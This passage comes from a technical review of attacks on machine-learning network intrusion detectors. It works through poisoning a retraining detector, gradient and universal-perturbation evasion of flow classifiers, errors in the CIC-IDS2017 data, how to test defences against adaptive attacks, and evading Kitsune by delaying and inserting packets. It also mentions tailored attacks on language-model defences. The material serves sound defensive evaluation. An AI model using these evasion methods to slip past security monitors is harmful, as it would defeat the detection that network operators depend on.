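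However, the chaff in this comparison came from schemes designed to raise the variance, which ANTIDOTE replaces with the median absolute deviation. An attacker who knew this would try to raise the median absolute deviation instead. They would have to spread chaff over many more intervals, because extreme values have little effect on a median while they are in the minority. That would take more effort and might be easier to notice, but the comparison doesn't measure how well it would work.

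### How far can poisoning move a mean?

For a simpler detector, we can calculate how much poison an attack needs. Suppose the detector stores the mean of $n$ training points and accepts any new point within a distance $r$ of it. An attack $3r$ from the mean gets through only if the mean first moves $2r$ towards it. The detector discards points outside the radius, so the most useful poisoned point lies on the boundary, in the direction of the attack.

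If the detector never drops old points, the $k$-th poisoned point moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$, because it is one point among $n+k$. After $m$ poisoned points, the total shift is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r}{n+k}\;\approx\;r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

A shift of $Dr$ therefore takes about $n(e^{D}-1)$ points. With $n=1{,}000$ and $D=2$, this is $1{,}000\times(7.39-1)$, or about 6,400 points. The number of points grows exponentially with the distance shifted. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006).

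But this resistance to poisoning also makes the detector slow to adapt when users change their behaviour, because it can't tell their traffic from the attacker's. Operators therefore prefer a window of fixed size, in which each new point replaces an old one. Kloft and Laskov analysed a rule that removes one point's worth of weight from the current mean, so each poisoned point moves the mean by $r/n$ however many came before. With this rule, the shift of $2r$ takes only 2,000 points. Dropping a random point instead gives the same result on average. In simulations, the mean also moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points when each new point replaced the stored point closest to it.

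These calculations assume that all new traffic comes from the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the new points and the rest is benign traffic centred on the original mean. Once the mean has moved by $Dr$, the next point changes it on average by

$$\frac{r}{n}\Big[\nu-(1-\nu)D\Big]$$

The poisoned points push the mean outwards at a constant rate, while the benign ones pull it back harder the further it has moved. The two balance at $D=\nu/(1-\nu)$, and the expected shift never exceeds that, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most about $0.05r$. For an initial 1,000 points, the attacker needs:

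| Required shift | Points, nothing dropped | Points, fixed window | Minimum share of traffic, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5r$ | 650 | 500 | 33% |
| $1r$ | 1,700 | 1,000 | 50% |
| $2r$ | 6,400 | 2,000 | 67% |
| $5r$ | 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The limit in the last column holds only if the detector keeps accepting the benign traffic. If the mean moves far enough for benign points to fall outside the radius, they stop pulling it back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe model and pauses learning when the false-positive rate passes a set threshold. With that threshold at 1%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about $0.06r$. However, an attacker who can deliberately trigger the safeguard can keep the detector from adapting.

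Kloft and Laskov also tested poisoning on real web requests, using 20 attacks from a public penetration-testing toolkit. The detector trained on 250 requests, and the attacker never had to send more than 35% of that number, or about 88. The mean moved roughly half as fast as in the fixed-window calculation, so the largest shift was about $0.18r$. These attacks must have started just outside the radius. By the formula above, that shift requires about 15% of the traffic, which would be hard to supply on a busy server but much easier on a quiet one.

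### Regret when the opponent reacts

Online learning theory, the study of models that update after every round, offers guarantees that seem made for a retraining detector. They bound the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Arora, Dekel and Tewari, in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), pointed out that the usual definition misses something when the opponent reacts. If $x_t$ is the defender's choice in round $t$ and the loss $f_t$ may depend on all choices so far, standard regret over $T$ rounds is

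$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x)$$

The second sum changes the defender's choice in each round but keeps the history that led up to it. It compares the defender with alternatives on the inputs that actually occurred. Policy regret compares the defender with someone who had made the same choice from the beginning, and so would have faced different inputs:

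$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x,\dots,x)$$

Suppose a defender decides each week whether to have analysts screen the new training data, which adds 1 to that week's loss. If analysts didn't screen the previous week's data, the attacker's chaff got into the model and this week's attack causes a loss of 8. If they did, the attacker gives up and causes no loss. Over 100 weeks, a defender who never screens loses 800 (ignoring the first week, which has no history). Standard regret changes one week's decision at a time, and screening in any single week would have raised that week's loss from 8 to 9, so the defender has no regret. But a defender who always screened would have lost only 100, so the policy regret is 700.

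Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent might punish the learner's first choice forever. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, a learner can make its average policy regret per round shrink towards zero by sticking with each choice long enough to see the reaction. A detector with a fixed training window can still face an attacker with unlimited memory, because the window only limits how long old data affect the detector.

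### Retraining against evasion and several attackers

Retraining can also work against the attacker, because the model the attacker studied may have been replaced by the time the attack arrives. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested white-box attacks on three types of classifier that were retrained daily. Attacks based on the current model sharply reduced its accuracy. When the attacker's knowledge was a day old, all three classifiers were over 90% accurate, even though their training data contained no evasive traffic.

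The experiment covered only three days of recorded traffic, the attacks were feature-level, and the attacker never poisoned the data. In that setting, retraining only makes the attacker's information out of date, whereas in the ANTIDOTE experiments the attacker used retraining to corrupt the model. elShehaby and Matrawy note that simple, blind changes to traffic work inconsistently, but would probably work as well after retraining as before because they don't depend on the model's details.

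A defender may also face several attackers at once and have too few analysts to label examples of each one's traffic. Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, simulated this with attackers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Each earned a reward for getting packets past a classifier and for doing so differently from the others. After each attack, a defending agent chose how to retrain. Its options ranged from automatic labels, which took no analyst time, to a limited number of labels from analysts. Four attackers took turns, with these average results:

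| Attacker | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Second | 96% | 35% | 92% |
| Third | 100% | 7% | 88% |
| Fourth | 94% | 4% | 92% |

Each retraining restored most of the accuracy, but the next attacker lowered it again. The attackers used different methods, so the defender needed new labels for each one. If their methods had been similar, one batch of labels might have been enough for all of them.

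The size of the drops is less convincing. The attacks were feature-level, and an accuracy of 4% suggests that nearly all the test packets were altered attacks, so the table is little evidence about false alarms. In another run, the attackers could make only changes 250 times smaller, yet the fourth attack still cut accuracy from 70.59% to 7.84%. Those percentages match 36 and 4 correct answers out of 51, so some of the test sets may have been very small. The classifier's accuracy had also fallen to 71% before that attack began, which suggests that earlier retraining had made it less reliable.

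## Flow classifiers and adversarial training

Most recent research on evasion uses classifiers trained on public collections of labelled flows. The best known is CIC-IDS2017, recorded on a test network in 2017. According to *cic ids2017*, a catalogue entry from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, it contains packet captures for each day and, for every day but the first, flow records labelled as benign or with a type of attack. Its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has much the same format. A researcher can download the table of flows, train a classifier on it and attack the classifier by editing values in the table, without sending any packets. This makes experiments easy to run, but it also causes many of their weaknesses.

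### From packets to a feature vector

A program called CICFlowMeter groups the captured packets into flows and computes roughly 80 numbers for each flow. Many of these numbers can be calculated from the others. If a client sends 12 packets in 2 seconds, its packet rate has to be 6 per second.

Before training, researchers rescale the features so that a byte count in the thousands doesn't outweigh a ratio near 1. They usually subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, or map its range to 0 through 1. Each flow is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier divides that space into benign and malicious regions.

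### One gradient step

A classifier with two features is enough to show how a gradient attack works. Let $x_1$ be the client's packet rate in tens of packets per second and $x_2$ the duration in tens of seconds. The classifier treats fast, short connections as suspicious:

$$z=2x_1-x_2-0.5,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the flow is malicious, and the classifier raises an alert when $z>0$. A malicious flow of 12 packets in 2 seconds has the features $(0.6,\,0.2)$, which gives $z=0.5$ and $p=0.62$, so the classifier raises an alert.

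The attacker wants to increase the loss, which for a malicious flow is $L=-\ln p$. Its gradient with respect to the features shows how the loss responds to a small change in each one:

$$\nabla_x L=(p-1)\,(2,-1)=(-0.76,\;0.38)$$

The loss rises if the rate goes down and the duration goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

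$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the flow moves to $(0.4,\,0.4)$. Its score falls to $-0.1$, and the classifier takes it for benign.

The step lowered the score by 0.6, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $2+1$. This sum grows with the number of features. If a classifier had 76 features with weights of 1 or $-1$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 would lower the score by about 1.5. Many changes that are each too small to matter can therefore flip a decision together.

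For a linear classifier, no other change within the limit does better than FGSM. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step may overshoot or head in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used, therefore recalculates the gradient after each short step:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

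Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the return to the permitted region.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. Each batch of flows needs new attacks because the previous update changed the model that the old attacks were designed to fool.

In the example, the altered flow at $(0.4,\,0.4)$ has a malicious probability of 0.475. One training update with a learning rate of 1 adds $0.525\times(0.4,\,0.4)$ to the weights and 0.525 to the constant:

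$$z=2.21x_1-0.79x_2+0.025$$

The altered flow now scores 0.59, so the classifier catches it. But a benign flow at $(0.2,\,0.3)$, which used to score $-0.4$, now scores 0.23 and triggers a false alarm. Benign flows in later batches will move the boundary back, and the final boundary will be a compromise between catching altered flows and avoiding false alarms. If benign and disguised malicious flows have nearly the same features, no boundary can do both.

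The repeated attacks also lengthen training. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured 1.2 minutes per pass through the training data for an ordinary network and 2.8 minutes for an adversarially trained one. Both took 0.8 milliseconds to classify traffic afterwards, so the extra time is needed only during training, though a detector that retrains daily needs it every day.

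A bigger problem is that adversarial training covers only the attacks it includes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted that training on images in which every pixel may change slightly gives only limited protection against changes that are limited in a different way. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found something similar for flows. They retrained six classifiers on equal parts clean and PGD-altered data. When they shifted the features blindly, without gradients, the retrained group was 51.2% accurate, compared with 51.8% for the original group.

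### Flows that could not exist

The gradient step above moved the malicious flow to 4 packets per second for 4 seconds. That makes 16 packets, but the attacker sent 12. If the packet count is also a feature and is still 12, no real connection could produce the resulting record.

Suppose the attacker actually spreads the 12 packets over 4 seconds. The rate falls to 3 per second, the features become $(0.3,\,0.4)$ and the score drops to $-0.3$, so the disguise works even better. But the rate feature has changed by 0.3, which is more than $\varepsilon$ allows. The limit therefore excludes a flow that the attacker could produce just by waiting, even though it allowed an impossible one.

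A small $\varepsilon$ means that a person will hardly notice the change to an image. This standard doesn't apply to flow records, where the practical size of a change depends on how the features are scaled. If the durations in a dataset run from 0 to 120 seconds and are mapped onto the interval from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 allows 3.6 extra seconds. If the largest flow has 100,000 packets, the same $\varepsilon$ allows 3,000 extra packets on a connection that had four. Nasir and colleagues also turned categories into numbers before attacking them, so a small change to such a feature may describe something halfway between two network protocols.

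Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried to make feature-level attacks more realistic. They divided the 76 features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into three groups:

| Features | What the attack may do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes in each direction, duration | Change them within the range seen in the data | 5 |
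| Packet and byte rates, average sizes, ratio of packets received to packets sent | Recalculate them from the first five | 8 |
| Everything else | Leave them alone | 63 |

These rules cut the effect of an iterated gradient attack by more than half. Results from unconstrained attacks may therefore greatly exaggerate what an intruder could do. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues required attacks to follow rules for valid traffic, but not the arithmetic that links one feature to another.

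Even the stricter rules are not fully realistic. Two of the five adjustable features count what the server sends back, which the attacker can influence but not set. The 63 fixed features include the average gap between packets, which has to change if the duration or the number of packets does. Constraints like these can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, because an attacker who edits real packets can change features that the rules hold fixed.

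### Errors in the benchmark data

The flow records are also unreliable. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic traces in CIC-IDS2017. Machine-learning models scored better on the corrected data.

Some of the errors came from CICFlowMeter. A TCP connection normally closes with a FIN packet from each side, but the program ended the flow at the first one. The remaining packets could then be recorded as a separate flow, with a very short duration and almost no data. Engelen and colleagues fixed this in their version of the program. A classifier trained on the original records could learn to recognise these fragments, whose features depend more on the software than on the attack.

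*Network Intrusion Detection*, another analysis of CIC-IDS2017, also found problems in how the flows had been extracted. Every algorithm in the comparison performed better on the paper's replacement dataset, which was computed from the same packets with a new program. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further flaws in both the labels and the packet capture. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and found that the successor has problems too.

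Models do better on corrected data, so the published scores look too low. Label errors can still distort a comparison between two defences if one is better at exploiting them. They also limit how accurately false positives can be measured. If 0.5% of the flows labelled benign are really attacks, a perfect detector appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Researchers couldn't use such a dataset to tell whether a detector reaches the much lower rates that a busy network needs.

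Three years after Liu and colleagues reported the errors, Zhang and colleagues took their training and test data from the files on the dataset's official website. They randomly split two days of traffic, so the test flows came from the same days and the same attacks as the training flows. Their detector's 99.78% accuracy therefore measures how well it recognises more of the same traffic. Its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.35%, since about 240,000 of the 388,000 test flows were benign.

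### How to test a defence

*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) observed that few studies of learned detectors include evasion in their threat models, and that the field had only partly dealt with adaptive attacks. Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence can easily pass a weak test.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the underlying weakness, for example by adding a step with no usable gradient or randomising the calculation. This stopped ordinary gradient attacks, but the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly by replacing the gradient-blocking step with a smooth approximation, averaging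 over the randomness or reformulating the search. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on this effect, and its claims held up.

One of the seven converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it was reportedly 80% accurate under a white-box attack, but only 67% accurate on altered images computed on a different network. An attacker who knows the network can do anything that one who doesn't can do, so the white-box attack must have missed alterations that would have worked. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the conversion.

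Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspicious, because each conflicts with the principle that an attacker with more options should never do worse.

| Result | Why the attack is probably too weak |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | A search with many steps should find at least as good a change |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge |
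| Random changes work where gradient attacks fail | The gradient search missed changes within its own limit |
| A larger limit doesn't help the attacker | Every smaller change is still permitted |
| An attack with no limit sometimes fails | It could turn the input into a different one altogether |

The same reasoning applies to adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use an attack that ignores it. If an adaptive attack does less damage than an oblivious one, that is evidence of a poor search, and we learn little about the defence from the result.

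By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected 13 of these defences and circumvented all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for another defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system, including any preprocessing, and concentrating on the parts that provide the protection. They also advise trying different objectives for the search, because even a perfect search can fail if its objective is poor. They don't think this work can be automated. Tailored attacks were similarly effective in an October 2025 evaluation of 12 defences for language models, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

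Measured robustness also depends on how a tester combines several attacks. If two attacks each fool the detector on a different 10% of the flows, average accuracy across the attacks is 90%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each flow lowers accuracy to 80%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the lower figure. A proof of robustness would remove the need to search for attacks, but only for changes within the limit it covers.

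### AMDS under its own adaptive attacks

AMDS, the defence that Olukola and Rahimi proposed, combines six classifiers and checks each flow for signs of tampering. It measures how uncertain the classifiers are, how much they disagree and how far the flow lies from normal traffic. It uses this distance to guess the type of attack, then gives more weight to the classifiers that do best against that type.

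The paper gives two quite different accuracy figures for CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The 84.9% is an average over seven attacks that ignore the defence, while the 94.4% is for a single adaptive attack. The two can't be compared directly. However, Olukola and Rahimi also tested three of the oblivious attacks alongside the adaptive ones, with these results:

| Attack | Accuracy of plain ensemble | Accuracy of AMDS | Share flagged as altered |
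|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, limit on each feature | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, limit on total distance | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, approximate gradients | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

Both adaptive attacks did less damage than either version of PGD. They were supposed to lower the score that AMDS uses to spot altered flows, but they didn't lower it at all. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the goals of avoiding all three warning signs and fooling the classifiers may conflict. It is at least as plausible that the attacks' search made no progress, because four of the six classifiers are built from decision trees. These have no useful gradient, so a gradient attack has to rely on the other two classifiers or on an approximation.

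The results for the two versions of PGD support the same conclusion. Both versions used a limit of 0.02, but one limited the total length of the change and the other limited the change to each feature. A change with a total length of 0.02 can't move any feature by more than 0.02, so the per-feature version could have used every change available to the other version, and many more. Yet it left accuracy about 13 points higher. A competent attacker with the per-feature limit should be able to reduce AMDS's accuracy to about 80% or lower.

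The plain ensemble, which voted without the extra components, also beat AMDS in every row. AMDS detected few of the altered flows. Olukola and Rahimi had set its threshold to flag 10% of unaltered flows, but in four of the five tests it flagged less than 10% of the altered ones.

AMDS did help against two of the seven attacks, both of them blind. Under random noise, the plain ensemble's accuracy was 54.5% and AMDS's was 83.8%. When every feature was shifted by one-twentieth of its standard deviation, the figures were 49.1% and 55.2%. AMDS's advantage in the average comes entirely from these two attacks, and it had learned its weights from examples of both. It is also unclear whether a connection could exist with every feature shifted by the same relative amount. If one could, an attacker would choose the shift every time, and accuracy would be 55% or less instead of 84.9%.

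The improvement came with more false alarms. The clean test flows were apparently all benign, since the reported F1 scores are exactly what that would produce. If so, the clean accuracy of 96.3% would mean a false-positive rate of 3.7%, compared with 1.7% for the plain ensemble and 0.7% for the adversarially trained one. On a network with a million flows a day, that would be about 37,000 false alarms a day instead of 17,000 or 7,000.

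Under attack on a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, AMDS was 52.7% accurate and the plain ensemble 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the low accuracy to the dataset's larger number of features, which makes attacks with the same limit more powerful. But when they halved the limit, the plain ensemble was still only 51.5% accurate, so the strength of the attacks can't be the main reason. They caution that two adaptive variants don't guarantee robustness, but the results don't support even the weaker claim that AMDS resists attackers who know about it.

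### A penalty that became a reward

Nasir and colleagues tried to improve adversarial training itself. Their method, LARAR, measures how much an attack changes the signals in each layer of a neural network, and adds a penalty to the loss for layers that change a lot. They tested it on UNSW-NB15:

| Network | Clean traffic | FGSM | PGD | Attack computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
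| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Even with LARAR, the attacks fooled the network about two-thirds of the time. The accuracies are far lower than those of AMDS, but the two papers set very different limits on how much an attack could change the features. Both scaled features by their standard deviation, and Nasir and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, 15 times the 0.02 in the AMDS experiments. Neither paper based its limit on an estimate of what an intruder can do.

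For both adversarially trained networks, PGD did less damage than a single FGSM step because of its settings. PGD started from a random point within 0.3 of each feature's original value, then took ten steps of 0.01. It could move a feature by at most 0.1 from that starting point, while FGSM moved every feature by the full 0.3. About a third of features would start more than 0.1 in the wrong direction and so couldn't even return to their original values. LARAR also used this weak attack for training. Tramèr and colleagues had warned against this, because training on a weak attack need not make a network robust to a strong one.

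There is also a problem with the penalty. It has the form

$$\beta\sum_{l} w^{(l)}\,V^{(l)}$$

where $V^{(l)}$ is the relative change in layer $l$, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $w^{(l)}$ is a weight that training can adjust. Training tries to make the total loss small, and $V^{(l)}$ is never negative, so the easiest way to reduce this term is to keep lowering the weight. Both weights started at 1 and ended at about $-19$. With a negative weight, a larger change in the layer reduces the loss, so the term rewards the vulnerability it was meant to penalise. If the weights fell steadily, this began after about the first of 20 passes through the data.

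Nasir and colleagues interpret the negative weights as stronger pressure to reduce vulnerability, but the negative sign means they encourage it. The measured changes in the layers shrank during training, but other terms in the loss also favor smaller changes. LARAR's small advantage over ordinary adversarial training may be real, but the proposed mechanism can't explain it. Nasir and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

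### One change for every flow

The attack by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of objective can matter. They attacked a detector trained by reinforcement learning that received a reward for each correct label. Its decisions had no effect on which flow came next, and it gave almost no weight to future rewards, so in practice it was an ordinary classifier.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that disguises many different flows. In the two-feature example, the attacker can find one without searching. The gradient of a linear classifier points in the same direction for every malicious flow, so lowering the rate and raising the duration always helps. For a neural network, the attacker has to search. Zhang and colleagues started with no change and went through about 600 training flows. Whenever the current change failed to alter the classifier's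 decision, they added a gradient step for that flow and trimmed the result to stay within the limit. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model to find the change, but can then apply it to new flows without further calculation.

With the usual objective, the universal change made the detector miss about 40% of attacks at the largest limits. The iterated gradient attack, which computes a separate change for each flow, also reached about 40%. Zhang and colleagues then tried a different objective, looking for a change that makes the network's output for the altered flow closely follow its output for the change alone. With this objective and a limit of 0.03, the detector missed about 90% of attacks.

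An attack that allows a separate change for each flow could have applied this universal change to all of them, so it should also have reached at least 90%. The usual objective must have led it to poor solutions. A tester who used only the standard attack would have concluded that the detector still caught about 60% of disguised attacks, but a better search reduced that to 10%.

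## Kitsune and attacks that change real packets

An intruder can change a flow record only by sending different packets, and must accept whatever features the detector computes from them. Kitsune, an anomaly detector that Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues presented in *Kitsune* (2018), is a good test of how much protection this constraint gives, because every packet affects many of its features at once. It is small enough to run on a cheap router, and it uses only the timing, size and addresses of packets, so it works on encrypted traffic.

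### How Kitsune scores a packet

Kitsune keeps running statistics for each sender, each pair of machines and each connection. Storing recent packets would take too much memory, so it stores only a weight (a count of packets), a sum and a sum of squares, and lets old values fade. When a packet arrives $t$ seconds after the previous one, Kitsune first multiplies the stored numbers by

$$d_\lambda(t)=2^{-\lambda t}$$

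and then adds the new packet. With $\lambda=1$, old values lose half their weight every second. With $\lambda=0.01$, this takes 100 seconds. Kitsune uses five values of $\lambda$ and computes 23 statistics for each, which gives 115 features.

Suppose a security camera sends a 200-byte packet after one second of silence. For $\lambda=1$, the camera's earlier packets have a weight of 10 and a sum of 8,000 bytes, so their average size is 800 bytes. The second of silence halves the weight to 5 and the sum to 4,000. The new packet raises them to 6 and 4,200, so the average falls to 700 bytes. Kitsune does the same for the other values of $\lambda$, and for the connection and the pair of machines that the packet belongs to.

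It then splits the 115 features into small groups that tended to vary together during training. Each group has its own autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. Because it has only practised on normal traffic, it rebuilds unusual inputs badly. Suppose three features were always equal during training, so the autoencoder stores them as a single number. If the camera's packet produces the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the best the autoencoder can do is 0.5 for all three. Its reconstruction error is

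$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2+0.2^2+0.2^2}{3}}\approx 0.28$$

This works much like the residual in the PCA detector. A final autoencoder takes the errors from all the groups as input and reconstructs them, so it also detects unusual combinations of errors. Its reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score. Kitsune raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the highest score from training. It discards each packet after processing it.

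Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks against security cameras and other small devices. For each attack, Kitsune trained on the first million packets and was tested on the rest. It did better overall than two other detectors that also process each packet only once. One comparison used a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In one recording, a million packets spanned 33 minutes, so that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms every half hour.

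Mirsky and colleagues designed Kitsune on the assumption that all traffic during training is benign, and they warned that an intruder already on the network may escape detection. They suggested learning only from packets with low anomaly scores, but gradual poisoning evaded a similar filter in the PCA detector.

### From deceptive features to real traffic

Even an attacker who knows exactly which 115 numbers Kitsune would accept still has to find packets that produce them. There is no formula for this, because the calculation can't run backwards. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the difficulty like this:

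$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta^{*}+\eta$$

Here $z$ is the original traffic, $T$ is what the attacker does to it, and $\varphi$ computes the features. The original features are $x$, the attacker wants to change them by $\delta^{*}$, and $\eta$ is every other change the attack makes to them. In the last section's two-feature example, the attacker aimed for $(0.4,\,0.4)$, but slowing down the real packets gave $(0.3,\,0.4)$, so $\eta$ was $(-0.1,\,0)$. That side effect helped the attacker, but others make an attack easier to detect.

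Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack. Their own example was Android malware, but the conditions carry over to a port scan, in which an intruder checks which services a machine offers:

| Condition | What it means for a port scan |
|---|---|
| The change must be possible | The scanner can delay its packets or add more, but can't rewrite the target's replies |
| The attack must still work | The scan has to find the open ports |
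| The result must look plausible | An analyst who inspects the traffic shouldn't notice anything odd |
| The disguise must survive preprocessing | It still has to work if a firewall drops malformed packets before the detector sees them |

They also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-level attack exists within the constraints on real objects. This suggests an easy safety test, since a detector that no permitted feature vector can fool is also safe from real traffic. But the constraints have to permit everything that real traffic can do. The limit $\varepsilon$ in the same example was too narrow for that, so failing to find an attack within it would not have shown that the detector was safe.

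### Delays and extra packets

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked Kitsune by changing packets. Their attacker didn't know the detector's model and never saw its output. In the easier case, the attacker knew how the detector computes its features, which is public information for Kitsune. The attacker could delay the attack's packets and insert extra ones that the target would ignore, but couldn't remove or reorder packets. Under the larger of two budgets, the attacker could add one packet for every two original ones and extend the attack to as much as five times its original duration.

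The search has two stages. The first trains two neural networks against each other on benign traffic that the attacker has collected. One network alters the attack's features, and the other is trained to distinguish the result from benign traffic, so it stands in for the unknown detector. The first network's training also penalises large changes, so the network produces benign-looking features close to the original ones. The second stage looks for traffic with those features. It works on several versions of the traffic at once, computing the features of each and moving all the versions towards those that have come closest to the target features.

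Han and colleagues tested six attacks on Kitsune. The evasion rate is the share of previously flagged attack packets that no longer trigger an alert:

| Attack | Evasion rate, features known | Evasion rate, no features known | Cost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 99% | 83% | 3.0 times as long |
| Fuzzing (random commands) | 99% | 83% | None (24% shorter) |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% | 4.1 times as long |
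| Denial of service | 79% | 53% | 39% less bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% | 4.0 times as long |
| Distributed denial of service | 56% | 33% | 36% less bandwidth |

The decay formula helps explain why delays are so effective. If packets arrive every $g$ seconds, the stored weight settles at $1/(1-2^{-\lambda g})$. With $\lambda=1$, slowing down from 100 packets per second to 20 cuts the weight from 145 to 29. This hardly hurts an intruder, because the port scan still took only 27 seconds instead of 7. Slowing a flood undermines its purpose, which is volume. The distributed attack's anomaly scores started so high that many packets still exceeded the threshold after the scores fell by more than 99.99%.

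To check that the attacks still worked, Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on virtual machines. The botnet scan still found all eight open devices, the port scan found the same three ports, and all 60 password guesses went through. Because the traffic was recorded, the attacker never had to react to a live target. The extra packets rarely triggered alerts themselves, but the paper reports no test with a firewall that removes them first.

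The evasion rates count packets, but an analyst may need only one alert to discover an intrusion. The reported precision and recall imply that Kitsune originally flagged about 7,400 of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet test and about 150 of the 1,921 benign ones, a false-positive rate of about 8%. After the disguise, about 40 malicious packets still triggered alerts, and an analyst would have to find them among the 150 false alarms. A threshold that kept false alarms manageable on a busy network would have made evasion even easier.

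Kitsune's features seem to be a large part of the problem. When its autoencoders used flow features from CICFlowMeter instead, the evasion rate for the botnet scan dropped from 99% to 39%. But the same change raised the rate for a support vector machine from 40% to 85%. An earlier white-box attack did worse than this one in every comparison, even though it could use the detector's actual output. An attacker with that access and a better search should be able to evade detection more often than the table shows.

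Timing is also the weak point of a detector that Mathews, Wright and Hopper tested in *Tracing the Chain* (2026). It looks for stepping stones, hacked machines through which an intruder relays a connection, by matching traffic entering a machine or network with traffic leaving it. With several common protocols, it found over 99% of relayed connections at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Padding the packets hardly affected it, but modest random delays made it much less accurate. Even without delays, that false-positive rate may be too high for a busy network.

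### Removing the most exploitable features

Han and colleagues also proposed a defence. They ran their own attack, measured how far it moved each feature towards its target value, and removed the 20% of features that the attack could exploit most easily. In most cases, this lowered the evasion rate by more than 50%. Adversarial training helped less, and its results were inconsistent. Han and colleagues think this is because the attack's search for packets can still exploit the same weak features.

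The paper doesn't report whether the attacker knew which features had been removed. An attacker who knew could restrict the search to the remaining 92. Knowing the exact features matters less than one might expect, though, since the attacker who knew none of them still hid 83% of the botnet packets.

Han and colleagues report that removing features changed the detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by at most 5%. However, F1 is not very sensitive to false alarms when most of the test traffic is malicious. In the botnet test, doubling the false alarms from 150 to 300 would have lowered Kitsune's F1 score by about 0.01.

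### Learning from what gets through

Other researchers assume that the attacker can see whether traffic passes. This is realistic if the detector controls a firewall that blocks suspicious connections. A detector that only alerts analysts gives the attacker no such feedback, and every failed attempt might attract the analysts' attention.

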